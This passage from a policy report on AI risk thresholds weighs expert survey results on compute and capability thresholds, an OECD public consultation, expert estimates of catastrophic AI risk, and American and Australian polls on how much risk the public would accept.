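| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

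Self-interest could explain the first three rows, since companies would have to pay for the extra scrutiny, write the notifications and perhaps keep some models closed. But people who train models may also know better how loosely compute tracks what a model can do. The private sector also includes more than AI developers, and the respondents who agreed to be named include staff of PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, as well as of Google and Microsoft.

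These averages may come from very small groups. All five private-sector averages are multiples of 1/12 and all five of the others are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the comparison covers about 12 people from companies and 33 others, or a small multiple of those numbers. In a group of 12, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the average by a third of a point.

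The overall results therefore depend on who responded. If half of the sample had come from the private sector and had answered like the private-sector respondents in the table, the average for using compute thresholds to pick out systems for scrutiny would have been about 0.31 instead of 0.68.

Both groups' answers on open models are also hard to translate into a design, because the statement didn't specify whether the separate thresholds would limit risk or capability, and the case for a stricter limit is much better for capability than for harm.

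### The OECD's consultation

Anyone could answer the six open questions in the OECD's *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024), and 45 participants did so between late July and the start of October. None of the questions was about the number of tiers, so the consultation is mainly useful on compute:

| View of compute thresholds | Participants |
|---|---|
| Combine them with other types of threshold | 26 |
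| Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk | 25 |
| They allow checks before development and deployment | 19 |
| They can quickly become outdated | 14 |
| Strongly opposed to using them | 4 |
| Compute thresholds are enough by themselves | 3 |

These views overlap, because someone can think compute is a poor proxy and still want to use it as a first filter. Participants also suggested thresholds based on capability (19), the setting of use and number of users (14), the likelihood and severity of harm (13), and autonomy (11). A threshold on the number of users would have an advantage for harms that build up slowly. A model that gives slightly wrong medical advice does little damage with 1,000 users but a great deal with 100 million, even though its capability is the same.

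The consultation was open to the public, but many respondents were specialists. Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who disagree about the value of compute thresholds, both took part, and participants often recommended their papers. At least three people answered both the consultation and the expert survey, so the two are not fully independent. Some responses added little. For example, ACT | The App Association, a trade body for small technology companies, asked the OECD in *Comments of ACT* to follow the association's policy documents and took no position on how to arrange thresholds.

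### How far to trust the survey

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. The sample was small, and about 61% of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Some of the people who developed the proposals also rated them. Heim was a named respondent, and so was Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 paper that brought the British figures into the AI debate.

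The questionnaire included many statements about how to design thresholds but none about whether thresholds are a good idea, which some experts questioned in their written comments. People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. An upper limit, a lower limit and ALARP each sound sensible by themselves, so this tendency may have raised their scores more than the scores for statements that made experts choose between designs.

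The experts answered about seven months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and almost two years before OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. They strongly supported checking models against thresholds before deployment (1.46), but less so during training (0.83) and still less before training (0.46). They might rate earlier checks higher after the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. They might also be less comfortable with capability thresholds after seeing how often companies couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one.

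*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the account of the summit meeting on thresholds, warns against applying the same standard to every domain when the evidence differs. Cybercrime, for instance, is an established problem whose victims can be counted, while the risks from autonomous models are newer. This supports the survey's result on separate capability thresholds. Some participants also worried about groupthink, because AI developers often set thresholds for the same few dangers.

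### What experts expect

A later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers how much harm experts expect from AI, not how much they would accept. In late 2025, its 272 experts estimated the likelihood of harm from 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. They answered in three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons.

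The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 AI risks if organisations and governments add no further safeguards. With practical safeguards, they still put it above 10% for five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times the usual upper threshold of 1 in 10,000 for a nuclear plant. The comparison is rough, because the nuclear figure applies to one plant and the experts estimated the risk from all AI systems. But if the 2% were split equally among 50 models, each model's risk would still be four times the nuclear threshold. If the experts are right, a regulator that adopted the British figures would have to put many models in the top tier, and adding more tiers below it would make little difference.

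However, the experts used Saeri and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe, which covers very different harms: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. This equates one death with $100,000, whereas the Californian and New York laws equate it with $20 million. Ordinary cybercrime may already cost $500 billion a year, so AI could pass the financial limit by adding a fifth to that in one year, without killing anybody. A 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean a 10% chance of mass death or almost no chance of it. Separate estimates for deaths and financial losses would have been more useful for setting thresholds, for the same reason that the experts in the earlier survey wanted separate limits.

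Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference point for comparing risks and say it isn't an objective threshold.

### What the public would accept

Recent American polls show strong support for caution but reveal little about where to set risk thresholds or how to structure them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

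A year earlier, 64% had wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the question's wording may have raised that figure, since few people would argue for unsafe technology. "Proven safe" also can't be applied as a threshold until someone decides how small a risk counts as safe.

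*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, who also worked on the study by Saeri and colleagues, puts aviation's risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year.

Those two figures would lead to very different thresholds. A model has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so a regulator might use the 150 deaths a year instead. A limit of 150 expected deaths a year would allow a 1.5% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The American rail limit for an event of that size is 150,000 times stricter. People who ask for AI to be as safe as flying are probably thinking of many small accidents rather than a 1.5% yearly chance of such an attack.

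Eighty percent of the Australians also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. Their acceptable limit must therefore be below 1%, but we can't tell from this answer how far below.
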